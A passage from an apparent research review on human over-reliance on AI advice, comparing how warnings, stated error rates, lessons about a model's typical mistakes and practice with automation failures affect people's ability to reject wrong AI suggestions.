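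In the second experiment, the warning cut over-reliance by about 13 percentage points and did not change under-reliance. On these similar samples, d′ rose from about 2.1 to 2.5, so the warned group was better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones. The warning contained no information about which suggestions were wrong, so it probably helped by getting some people to look at the tissue. Individual results varied so widely that a minority of participants probably followed most of the wrong suggestions while many others followed none. If about 13 people in 100 stopped copying the AI and started judging the samples themselves, that would be enough to produce the improvement.

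A warning can therefore help users tell correct AI answers from wrong ones when they have the skill to check but are not using it. The Estonian pupils lacked that skill because they mostly could not solve the puzzles.

The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning, but this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Both results are imprecise, so they conflict less than they appear to. Their average, weighted toward the more precise result, is a fall in over-reliance of about 9 points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 16).

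Even that would leave most of the problem unsolved. In the third experiment, people who read the warning and worked with the AI misclassified 32% of the samples on which it was misleading. The 78 people who read the warning but worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of those samples.

Vicente and Matute were mainly interested in what happened after the AI was gone, and they found that people who had worked with it kept making its characteristic mistake. In the second experiment, the unwarned group misclassified 28% of the relevant samples on their own, and the warned group misclassified 14%. In the third, the unwarned group misclassified 24% and the warned group 15%, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI's help. The researchers conclude that the warning protected people, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people without AI. But the warned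 and unwarned groups did not differ significantly in that experiment, so it supports the conclusion less strongly than the researchers suggest.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"?

The error rate and the accuracy rate in the first experiment are equivalent, but Vicente and Matute expected the error rate to make people more careful. The averages fit this expectation. People told the error rate followed 13% of wrong suggestions, compared with 20% for people told the accuracy rate. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers highlight the error rate when they describe a system.

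The evidence for that particular wording is thin. The group that read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group with no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. It never differed significantly from the group that read "80% correct". A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the wording runs from a 19-percentage-point decrease in the share of wrong suggestions people followed to a 5-point increase. Earlier research is divided. Vicente and Matute cite one experiment in which the wording changed how much people used an automated aid. They also cite one by Kim and Song in which people accepted less advice after reading either version than after reading neither.

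A developer who has to publish a figure might as well state the error rate, since doing so takes no extra effort and rejections of correct suggestions barely changed (7% against 6%). However, this choice is unlikely to help much.

Participants' own estimates suggest that knowing the AI's error rate is not what protects people from its errors. The group given no figure followed the AI's errors most often, yet it estimated the error rate most accurately. Its average estimate afterwards was 22%, compared with a true rate of 16.7%. The group that had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and the group that had read "80% correct" estimated 35%.

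### When the figure is news

A stated error rate ought to matter more if it differs from what people already assume. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* with 545 Americans and transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it.

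The researchers selected the AI's guesses so that it was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. About half the participants learned this figure before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI's guess: figure hidden | Switched to AI's guess: figure shown | Change from own first guesses: figure hidden | Change from own first guesses: figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
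| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who didn't see the accuracy figure expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, and they switched about equally often whichever AI they had. Figures of 20% and 40% were lower than people expected, and those who saw them switched less. The 60% figure matched what people expected and made no significant difference.

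With the worst AI, accuracy fell from about 31% to 26% among people who weren't shown the figure and stayed at about 25% among those who were. Showing the figure therefore prevented a loss of about 5 points, but it didn't lead to better final answers. The group that saw it happened to start lower, before either group knew there was an AI.

Participants in Bhattacharya and colleagues' study seem to have rejected more of the AI's guesses rather than become better at telling right ones from wrong ones. They learned how many of the guesses were right but not which ones. When four guesses in five are wrong, someone who rejects more of them at random will usually do better, so the result can be explained without assuming that anyone spotted a bad guess.

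The results for the best AI suggest that to act sensibly on an AI's error rate, people also need some idea of how often they are wrong themselves. Accepting all its guesses would have made participants right 60% of the time, but their final guesses were right 46% of the time when they were told its error rate and 48% when they weren't. On their own, they had been right about 37% of the time but were, on average, about 60% confident in their guesses. People who overrate their own judgement that much will see no reason to defer to an AI that is right 60% of the time.

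### Telling people to stay sceptical

Some messages include advice on how to handle errors as well as a warning that they happen. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), researchers at Paderborn University told some participants to use an AI's advice but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They also told these participants that some errors would be obvious and that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest. They told the others that the AI was very good but could still make some errors, and that they should use it.

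The study had 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online. They either judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, or sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples. Everyone did the task alone first and came back on another day to do it with a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45%, and returned to 90%.

The researchers used signal detection theory, but their d′ measures how well people told real pictures from fake ones (or one type of shape from the other), whereas d′ in the rest of these comparisons measures how well people told wrong advice from right. They calculated d′ for each person with and without the AI and took the difference as the effect of the advice, then repeated this separately for right and wrong advice.

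In an invented example, a user working alone labels 69% of the fake pictures and 31% of the real ones as fake, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. With right advice, the shares become 89% and 11%, and d′ rises to about 2.5 (+1.5). With wrong advice, they become 57% and 43%, and d′ falls to about 0.35 (−0.65). An ideal user would gain just as much from right advice and lose nothing from wrong advice. A user who ignored the AI would show no change in either case.

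The AI was usually right, so there was much less data on wrong advice. The researchers therefore used a Bayesian model, which estimates each person's d′ together with the group's and gives a wider range of plausible values where there is less data.

| Change in d′ from working alone | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Right advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
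| Wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical group gained less from right advice, by about 0.13, and the plausible range for that difference excludes zero. It may also have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be zero. If the instruction did anything, it made people use the advice a little less, whether the advice was right or wrong. Even this is doubtful, because the two groups agreed with the AI about equally often.

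In the abstract, the researchers state that the instruction worsened performance, which is a stronger claim than their results justify. Later in the paper, they describe no overall change and a small tendency to do worse. The sceptical group also did not fall behind the neutral group as the AI deteriorated. Its d′ in that phase was 1.4, against 1.3 for the neutral group, and the ranges overlapped almost completely. Of the four experiments, only the laboratory version with shapes suggested a benefit.

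Participants noticed the AI getting worse and reported less trust and more distrust at that point. But when the AI recovered, both groups performed just as they had before the decline.

### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

Bo and colleagues, who asked people for their answers both before and after showing them the advice, got the best result for a disclaimer on a language model. About 100 people saw GPT-4o answers that all carried the same note, beginning "Remember to verify this information", and about 100 saw the answers without it. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars.

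| | Logic, no note | Logic, note | Jars, no note | Jars, note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| c | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

In these rates for the jars, "accepting" the advice means moving more than halfway towards it, and "wrong" advice is advice that would not have improved the person's estimate if followed. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates.

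On the logic questions, people with the note rejected more wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones, which is consistent with better discrimination. On the jars, they rejected more of both right and wrong advice and d′ stayed the same, so any effect was a shift in criterion. None of the changes on the jars was statistically significant.

The difference may be because people can recheck a logical argument and find the flaw, but can't recount jellybeans in a photograph. This explanation would fit the tissue experiments. Bo and colleagues suggest instead that the note added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting the AI's answers. Either way, people did not spend much longer on the advice.

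The improvement on the logic questions is uncertain. It comes from only two questions, so it could depend on something peculiar to the arguments GPT-4o gave for them. Bo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for their combined measure of appropriate reliance. Their tests appear to be one-sided, because they report p-values of 0.4 or 0.5 for nearly identical rates, where a two-sided test would give a value near 1. A two-sided test would probably give a p-value of about 0.08 for the combined measure. The final scores of the groups with and without the note did not differ significantly.

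On the logic questions, people who saw the note gained less confidence from following a wrong answer than from following a right one. No other group clearly showed this pattern, including those who saw GPT-4o's uncertain words highlighted. This may be another benefit of the note, since people who are less sure of a wrong answer may be more willing to correct it later.

Other recent tests of warnings about language models are less encouraging. In a study of medical students by Kıyak and colleagues, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on how often students changed their diagnoses. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't (p = 0.059). The notice may have made students argue more with ChatGPT without making them less likely to follow it.

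*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a similar split between attitude and behavior in a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues, who tried to discredit AI as a source before people read misinformation it had generated. People came to trust AI less in general, but the specific false claims influenced them as much as before.

### Does it matter where the warning appears?

The Paderborn researchers suspect that a disclaimer works better if it stays visible than if people read it beforehand, which might explain why Bo and colleagues found a benefit and the Paderborn study did not. Organisations can often choose where to put a disclaimer. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university chatbot that showed its warning about hallucinations only on the login page.

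But where the warning appeared doesn't fully explain the results. Vicente and Matute showed their warning once, before the task, and it worked in one of two experiments. Kıyak and colleagues displayed theirs prominently while students considered the advice, and it had no visible effect. How easily people could check the advice explains these results at least as well.

Repetition may also make a warning less effective. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop noticing a message that is usually irrelevant, and suggest showing disclaimers only where errors are especially likely. Their participants saw the note four times. Someone who uses a chatbot at work might see the same line thousands of times a year, and none of these experiments tested people after that much exposure. By now, many participants in the unwarned groups will already have seen such disclaimers, so the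 experiments may measure the effect of another reminder rather than a first warning.

### General and specific messages

A more specific message describes the cases in which an AI makes mistakes. All ten errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments involved the same mix of colours, but neither the general warning nor the 20% figure identified that mix.

An older example of such a message is the caution about unfamiliar data in Chiang and Yin's 2021 study, *You'd Better Stop!*. The caution reduced over-reliance, but this could mean either that people got better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice or that they rejected more of it overall. The results for BCG's cautioned consultants suggest that a message can be specific about the kind of task without helping much.

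*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that more targeted information looks promising but has little evidence so far. None of the experiments above randomly assigned some people to a general warning and others to a specific one, so the comparison relies on studies with different tasks and AI systems.

A specific warning can also be wrong, or become wrong when the supplier updates the model. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less after reading that it was biased. They recommend that warnings match the model's actual accuracy, which means someone has to keep measuring it.

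The earlier example shows how a specific message could help. The AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and 84 of them are among the 200 answers about long tables. A check takes 10 minutes and finds 60% of errors, and each missed error wastes 200 minutes. An analyst who knows only that 10% of answers are wrong should check all 1,000, which takes 10,000 minutes and catches about 60 errors. If the analyst also knows that most errors are in answers about long tables, they should check only those 200, because just 2% of the other answers are wrong. That takes 2,000 minutes and catches about 50 errors.

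## Teaching the specific mistakes of one model

Users rarely get a description as useful as the one about long tables, because someone first has to find out where the model fails. Researchers have tried to automate this by searching a model's past errors for patterns and turning them into lessons. In the first full test, people who took such lessons did better at judging blurred road photos with an AI's help, but no better at answering exam questions with GPT-3.5. A later study suggests that such lessons can help people predict which questions GPT-3.5 will get wrong, but the study had no control group and did not test whether people rejected wrong answers.

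### From errors to lessons

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide the method into four stages:

1. Researchers give the model questions with known answers and separate the ones it gets wrong from the ones it gets right.
2. Software looks for groups of similar questions that the model often gets wrong, and describes each group in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
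3. A lesson turns each description into a rule, such as not using the model for linear equations in one variable, and users practise applying it.
4. Researchers test whether the lesson worked.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues were the first to carry out all four stages, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). They used software to describe the patterns. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, users had to describe the patterns themselves, and only half did so accurately.

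The software places each photo or question in a mathematical space where similar items are close together. It then looks for regions where people would do better if they used the AI more, or less, than they normally do. A language model describes each region, and the software looks for counterexamples that show where the description is too broad or too narrow. In one case, the first description mentioned highways at night. The software then found a photo of a busy city street at night that lay outside the region, and the language model added that traffic was light.

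For each region, the user first practices on an example with the AI's answer available, then learns whether they and the AI were right. The lesson then shows a description of the region, advice to use or ignore the AI, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and more examples. For marketing questions, the advice was to rely on GPT-3.5, which was right 92% of the time, compared with 40% for people. These lessons cover a model's strengths as well as its failures.

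### Which patterns are worth teaching

A pattern is more useful if it accounts for many of the model's errors and if the model is usually wrong when the pattern applies. Stringham and colleagues measure the first property as coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall within the pattern. They measure the second as the error ratio, the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

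Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. One pattern matches 100 of the questions, and the model gets 60 of those wrong and 40 right. The pattern's coverage is 60 ÷ 200, or 0.30, and its error ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5.

A user who rejects every answer that matches the pattern and accepts all the others has a hit rate of 30%, the same as the coverage, and a false-alarm rate of 5% (40 out of 800). These two rates give a d′ of about 1.1. To catch more than 30% of the errors, the user would need other patterns or some other way of spotting errors.

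The error ratio compares those hits with the right answers that the user also rejects. At 1.5, the user rejects three wrong answers for every two right ones. Stringham and colleagues use a minimum of 0.5, at which a third of the matching answers are wrong. If users reject matching answers without checking them, a pattern with that ratio is worth following only when a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a needless rejection. They say that the minimum should depend on the use, and that a lower one may make sense in medical diagnosis.

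High coverage alone does not make a pattern useful. A pattern that matched all 1,000 questions would have a coverage of 1 but an error ratio of only 0.25, and it would not help the user decide which answers to doubt. The earlier pattern about long tables is more useful, with a coverage of 0.84 and an error ratio of about 0.72.

### Road photos and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested their lessons on two tasks. In one, people said whether a blurred road photo contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from 14 subjects while they could see GPT-3.5's answer and a one-sentence explanation.

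| Share of answers right | Road photos | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the photos, people who had taken the lessons scored 5.4 points higher than those who had not (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). The rough 95% confidence interval is 2 to 9 points. On the exam questions, the difference was close to zero, with an interval from about 5 points worse to 4 points better.

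The descriptions may not have caused the improvement on the photos. Another group, which practised on examples with feedback but got no descriptions, scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap between that group and the group given full lessons could easily be due to chance. The descriptions were also very vague. One covered streets and highways "with typical traffic conditions and without severe weather conditions", and another covered those "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage". It is hard to see how anyone could use these to predict which photos the AI would get wrong.

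The photo results also don't show whether people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because Mozannar and colleagues report accuracy but not hit rates or false-alarm rates. If the untaught group rejected 20% of the AI's right answers, it must have rejected about 67% of the wrong ones to reach 77.2% accuracy. That gives a d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, of about 1.3. With the same d′, people could have reached 82.5% accuracy just by rejecting fewer answers, both right and wrong. This may be part of what happened, since people who took the lessons pressed the "Use AI Answer" button more often (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%).

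The exam result is also weaker evidence against teaching than it looks. Everyone, including the people who got no lessons, saw a card with GPT-3.5's accuracy in various subjects. It showed 86% for psychology and sociology, 44% for moral scenarios and 42% for global facts. The control group had therefore already been told some of the model's weak subjects, and the experiment tested only what lessons added to that information. Some of GPT-3.5's explanations also included a statement that it could not answer the question, which is itself a warning.

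### Descriptions shown beside each item

A user who has learned a pattern in an AI's mistakes still has to notice when it applies. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, removed that step by showing a description of the AI's behavior next to each item it applied to. They recruited 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, one group worked alone, one had a simulated AI, and one had the same AI with descriptions of its weak spots.

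The AI got 8 of 30 answers wrong, and 7 of those errors were among the 10 items with descriptions. The described items together had a coverage of 0.88 and an error ratio of 2.3 by Stringham and colleagues' measures, so knowing about them should have been very useful.

On the review and bird tasks, people who had the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without descriptions. On satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, and the AI made no significant difference overall, with or without descriptions.

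The description helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker, which the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people without AI, but people who also saw the description did not. Here the description seems to have reduced over-reliance among people who could tell the birds apart.

With fake reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference on the reviews they accompanied, although they should have been even easier to use. There were only two possible answers, so by doing the opposite of what the AI recommended, people could get as much from an AI that is right 20% of the time as from one that is right 80% of the time. Anyone who reversed all ten verdicts that came with a description would have got seven right. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. With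 about 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

On the other 20 items, where the AI was right 95% of the time, Cabrera and colleagues report no significant difference between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had it without them. They still suggest that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for these items. That would be valuable, because a general warning could easily make people rely on it less.

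### Teaching what the model knows

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) did teach people before the task, which was again to spot fake hotel reviews, but they taught the cues a model uses rather than the mistakes it makes. For example, people who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests more often mention details such as the bathroom. Three experiments, each with 480 people, compared different tutorials and kinds of help.

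After a tutorial, people working without help judged about 60% of reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for the model. People did better with each of the five kinds of tutorial than with none, but the difference was significant for only two. Accuracy rose to about 70% when people saw the model's most important words highlighted in each review, with colours showing which answer each word supported. In the last experiment, tutorials also helped people who had highlights.

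This kind of lesson could help people check an answer, because it teaches them something about the subject. Someone who understands why "Chicago" is suspicious in a review of a Chicago hotel might realise that it means something else in a review of a New York hotel, where the model could go wrong. However, Lai and colleagues did not test this. The model had correctly classified all ten examples in each tutorial, so people saw none of its mistakes there. In a smaller interview study, all 12 people who saw examples were confused about why certain words counted as evidence, and several just memorised them.

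### Finding the patterns automatically

One possible reason the lessons had not helped with exam questions was that GPT-3.5's errors were too scattered to teach. To check this, Stringham and colleagues grouped the questions by existing labels, such as an exam question's subject or the skill a school maths problem is meant to test, and calculated each group's coverage and error ratio.

Some groups of questions met the minimum error ratio. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems, five skills together accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors. Among health questions from the exam set, two subjects accounted for 36.7% of errors. All the mathematics subjects in the exam set also met the ratio, so together they covered every maths error in that set. That last result might persuade someone to stop using GPT-3.5 for maths, but it would not help them decide which maths answers to doubt.

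Few organisations have such neat labels, so software has to find the patterns. Stringham and colleagues compared four methods and had a language model score how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the questions that a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. This method's average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the set of questions. The method from Mozannar and colleagues scored between 2.4 and 3.1.

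A description with a middling score can still mislead users. One known pattern was virology, and the closest description from any method was "requires understanding of biological or biochemical mechanisms", which scored 3. A user who learned this would doubt GPT-3.5 on many health questions that it usually gets right. The scores may also overstate how well the methods work, because a method loses no points for reporting false patterns. A method that listed virology and five weaknesses that GPT-3.5 doesn't have would score as well as one that listed only virology.

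So poor descriptions may be one reason the lessons failed with exam questions. None of these studies tested this directly by teaching some people the automatic descriptions and others the known patterns.

### Predicting failures before and after a lesson

The other possibility was that the lessons had worked but the test had not detected it. Mozannar and colleagues measured team accuracy, which depends partly on how well people can answer the questions themselves. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. The participants could answer yes, no or uncertain, and did not have to solve the questions. They then took lessons based on Mozannar and colleagues' original descriptions and answered the same questions again.

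Scores improved for 18 of the 20 people (p = 0.0009). Stringham and colleagues report an effect size they call large (Cohen's d = 0.88). The p-value implies that they divided the average improvement by the standard deviation of individual improvements, so d reflects the consistency of the improvement more than its size. Scores rose by an average of 20 percentage points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points for those with one.

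The results varied a great deal by subject.

| Type of question | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| No matching description | 0% | 63% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Most of the subjects where people's predictions improved were named in the descriptions, while those where predictions got worse were not. People seem to have applied the descriptions too broadly. They were taught that GPT-3.5 was good at sociology, for example, and apparently counted moral scenarios as part of it. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lessons and only 3 times afterwards. If they had acted on these predictions, the lessons would have increased their over-reliance on GPT-3.5 in a subject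 where it was right only 44% of the time, according to Mozannar and colleagues' card.

The opposite happened with statistics and machine learning. After learning that GPT-3.5 was bad at mathematical questions, people became less willing to use it for these subjects too, which lowered their scores. Teaching a pattern can therefore make users rely on the model too much or too little if they can't tell which questions the pattern covers. Showing them pairs of similar questions where only one fits the pattern, such as a moral question and a sociology question, might help.

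### How much of the improvement came from the lessons?

Without a control group, we can't tell whether the teaching caused any improvement. People saw the same 20 questions twice, so they had more time to think about them and may have understood the task better the second time. The second possibility is serious because, in a pilot with six people recruited online, some misunderstood the instructions and others gave nonsensical reasons. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses.

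They then recruited doctoral students in language technology, and friends of those students, through their own network. This made the task easier to explain, but the participants were probably more motivated than typical AI users and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The improvement was larger among people with less background in computer science, which is encouraging, but people who know a researcher may still try harder than employees on a compulsory course.

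The scoring may also have made the lessons look more effective than they were. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and the expected response seems to have been "uncertain". Before the lessons, people had no descriptions to compare the questions with, so they could hardly have known to respond this way, and none of their responses counted as correct. If these were 5 of each person's 20 questions, the rise from 0% to 63% on them would add about 16 percentage points to the average score, which could account for much of the overall gain.

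Seeing the questions twice is unlikely to explain the rise from 13% to 87% on global facts, a subject that the descriptions named. The lessons probably taught people some facts about where GPT-3.5 fails.

### Why better predictions may not mean better answers

In the invented case, a user who accepts everything gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right. After learning the pattern, the user rejects all 100 matching answers, 40 of which were right, and answers those questions alone. If the user gets only 35 right, the total falls to 795, even though the hit rate has risen from zero to 30%. If the user gets 70 right, the total rises to 830.

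The lesson therefore raises team accuracy only if users can outperform the AI on the questions it is bad at. This may explain the exam result. People got about 53% right on their own, and GPT-3.5 got between 42% and 44% in its three weakest subjects on the card. If people also scored 53% in those subjects, answering without GPT-3.5 would gain them about 10 points in three of the 14 subjects, or roughly 2 points overall. The experiment was too imprecise to detect a gain that small.

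The road photos didn't have this problem because there were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. This may be why the lessons seemed to work there, although the two tasks also used different AI systems and different descriptions.

But predicting when an AI will fail is different from catching an error in its answer. Stringham and colleagues asked people whether they would use the AI for a question, and people could decide that from the topic alone. At work, people usually have a finished answer in front of them, and a fluent explanation may persuade them to trust it even on a topic where they know the AI is unreliable. The BCG consultants learned that GPT-4 was unreliable at solving problems, and many still accepted its choice of brand.

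A better test would show people finished answers and let them send the ones they reject to an expert. Their own skill at answering the questions would then matter much less. An organisation could use the same arrangement, since an employee who can't correct an answer can still send it to someone who can.

### Lists that go out of date

On the school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five skills that met the minimum error ratio, and GPT-4o had only one. GPT-3.5's five skills covered 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o's one covered 11.2%. A single pattern is easier to remember, but someone who learned it perfectly would still have no warning about nearly 89% of GPT-4o's errors. Models from the same company also differed. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had four patterns, while the smaller Sonnet and Haiku each had seven.

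Following an outdated pattern can be worse than having none. Suppose the supplier updates the model in the invented case, and it now gets only 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong, including 10 of the 100 that match the pattern. Coverage falls to 0.10 and the error ratio to about 0.11. A user who still rejects every matching answer catches 10 of the 100 errors but also rejects 90 of the 900 correct answers. Both rates are 10%, so d′ is zero.

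Cabrera and colleagues propose sending users new descriptions with each new version of a model. They say developers leave some known failures unfixed because fixing one can cause others, and because the necessary training data may be expensive or hard to find.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a collection of AI failures can become outdated. Between May and July 2026, the researchers wrote simple questions and kept those that at least one of several current models got wrong at least once in a few tries. By November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the final 544 questions correctly on a single try. The share of failed answers fell from 14.3% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 6.6% with Claude Fable 5.2.

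Most of the remaining errors came from misreading an image, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested. The most frequent problems were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, also reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. So a current failure list might include a warning about questions on images, especially those that involve counting or objects that partly hide each other.

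Making the list more specific is harder. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four, with small changes such as different names or layouts. A model that lacked a particular skill should have failed most of the questions in a family. But among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed question. A user who saw a model miscount the mugs in one picture would therefore learn little about how it would do with a similar picture.

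A model may also get the same question right on one try and wrong on another. On average, such questions accounted for about half of the shortfall in reliability. A user could not tell from any description of the question which attempts would fail.

People's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to where a model will fail. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, people did best on questions about images and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Users who check only the answers they would have found hard are therefore likely to miss the model's mistakes. A short lesson could correct this, and it may stay accurate for longer than a list of particular mistakes.

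Even so, a broad pattern has a low error ratio when the model is nearly always right. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model in the test, got 97.8% of answers right. Even if all its errors had been on questions with images, it would have given about 25 right answers to those questions for every wrong one, an error ratio of only 0.04. Rejecting all those answers would make little sense. Checking them would be more reasonable, since people typically needed about a minute per image question and got about nine in ten right. At that rate, a user would spend nearly half an hour for each error caught, and probably longer in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had got wrong. That may be worthwhile when counting surgical instruments after an operation, but not when captioning holiday photos.

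## Practice with AI mistakes and feedback

People who have encountered an automated aid's mistakes during practice tend to catch the next mistake of the same kind more often than people who have only been told that the aid makes mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in Berlin where engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft. But the samples were small, and practice with one kind of mistake did not seem to make the students warier of other kinds.

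### When the aid is wrong and when it is silent

Automation researchers distinguish two ways an aid can mislead its user. In a commission error, the user follows a wrong recommendation, which is over-reliance as defined earlier. In an omission error, the user overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a lawyer using an AI to review a contract makes a commission error if she deletes a harmless clause because the AI objected to it. She makes an omission error if she accepts a harmful clause because the AI didn't mention it.

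*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how easily people miss events when an automated aid fails to flag them. In one experiment, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching some gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that told them when to respond. The aid missed six of 100 events, and students who had it overlooked an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong prompts, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always right.

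On average, these students thought that about 18% of the aid's prompts were wrong, when the true figure was 6%. As in the experiments with tissue samples, knowing that an aid makes mistakes was not enough to get people to check it.

The aid still raised the average number of right responses from 72 to 83 on the 88 events it handled correctly, which more than made up for the extra errors.

### A briefing about both kinds of error

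*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether training could reduce these errors. The NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students did the same task, alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's prompts against the gauges and map, and others were told that they must. A third group was also told that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what the two kinds of error are, and how to avoid them.

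| Training | Wrong prompts followed (of 6) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 | 36% |
| "You must check" | 3.31 | 45% |
| "You must check", plus briefing on errors | 2.59 | 57% |

The briefing reduced commission errors but did not significantly change omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the whole experiment. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen prompt did not reduce either kind of error, nor did having a second person.

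The briefed group followed between 0.4 and 2.1 fewer wrong prompts than the group with the usual training, by a rough calculation from the published averages. Skitka reports that the briefed group also did significantly better than the group that was only told it must check, but from the published figures, that gap of 0.7 looks like it could be due to chance. The report gives no false-alarm rate for the three groups, so the briefed students may also have ignored more of the aid's correct prompts.

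One likely reason the briefing helped with only one kind of error is that a wrong prompt still shows users when to check a gauge, but they get no cue when the aid misses something. To catch what it misses, they have to keep watching everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to save them.

The same research programme also studied professional aircrews in *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001). According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem for two-pilot crews in a NASA simulator.

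### Hearing about failures and meeting them

Skitka's students only heard about the errors. In the 2008 paper *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared hearing about an aid's failures with experiencing them.

The researchers recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, and first taught them to find and repair faults by hand in a spacecraft's life-support system. On another day, the students learned to use an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested what to do. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In the practice session, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they noticed. The aid worked perfectly for the other half.

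In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% (about eight people) overlooked this fault, compared with 18% (about two people) of those who had experienced missed alarms in practice. During the quiet minutes before earlier faults, the second group had also looked at the system's readings about a third more often (19 times a minute against 14).

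When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the gap had almost closed, at 22% against 18%. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from one missed alarm during the work as the others had learned from practice. But they were bound to find out about the miss, because a missed fault in this simulator drives the cabin's readings out of range. An analyst who passes on a wrong figure from a chatbot may never learn that it was wrong.

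### Practice helps with the failure people practised on

Experiencing missed alarms did not make the students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. On the nine faults before the first missed alarm, both groups checked about 60% of the readings relevant to confirming its diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

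That final comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then everyone had experienced missed alarms. The checks on the first nine faults are better evidence, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in an experiment with 23 people.

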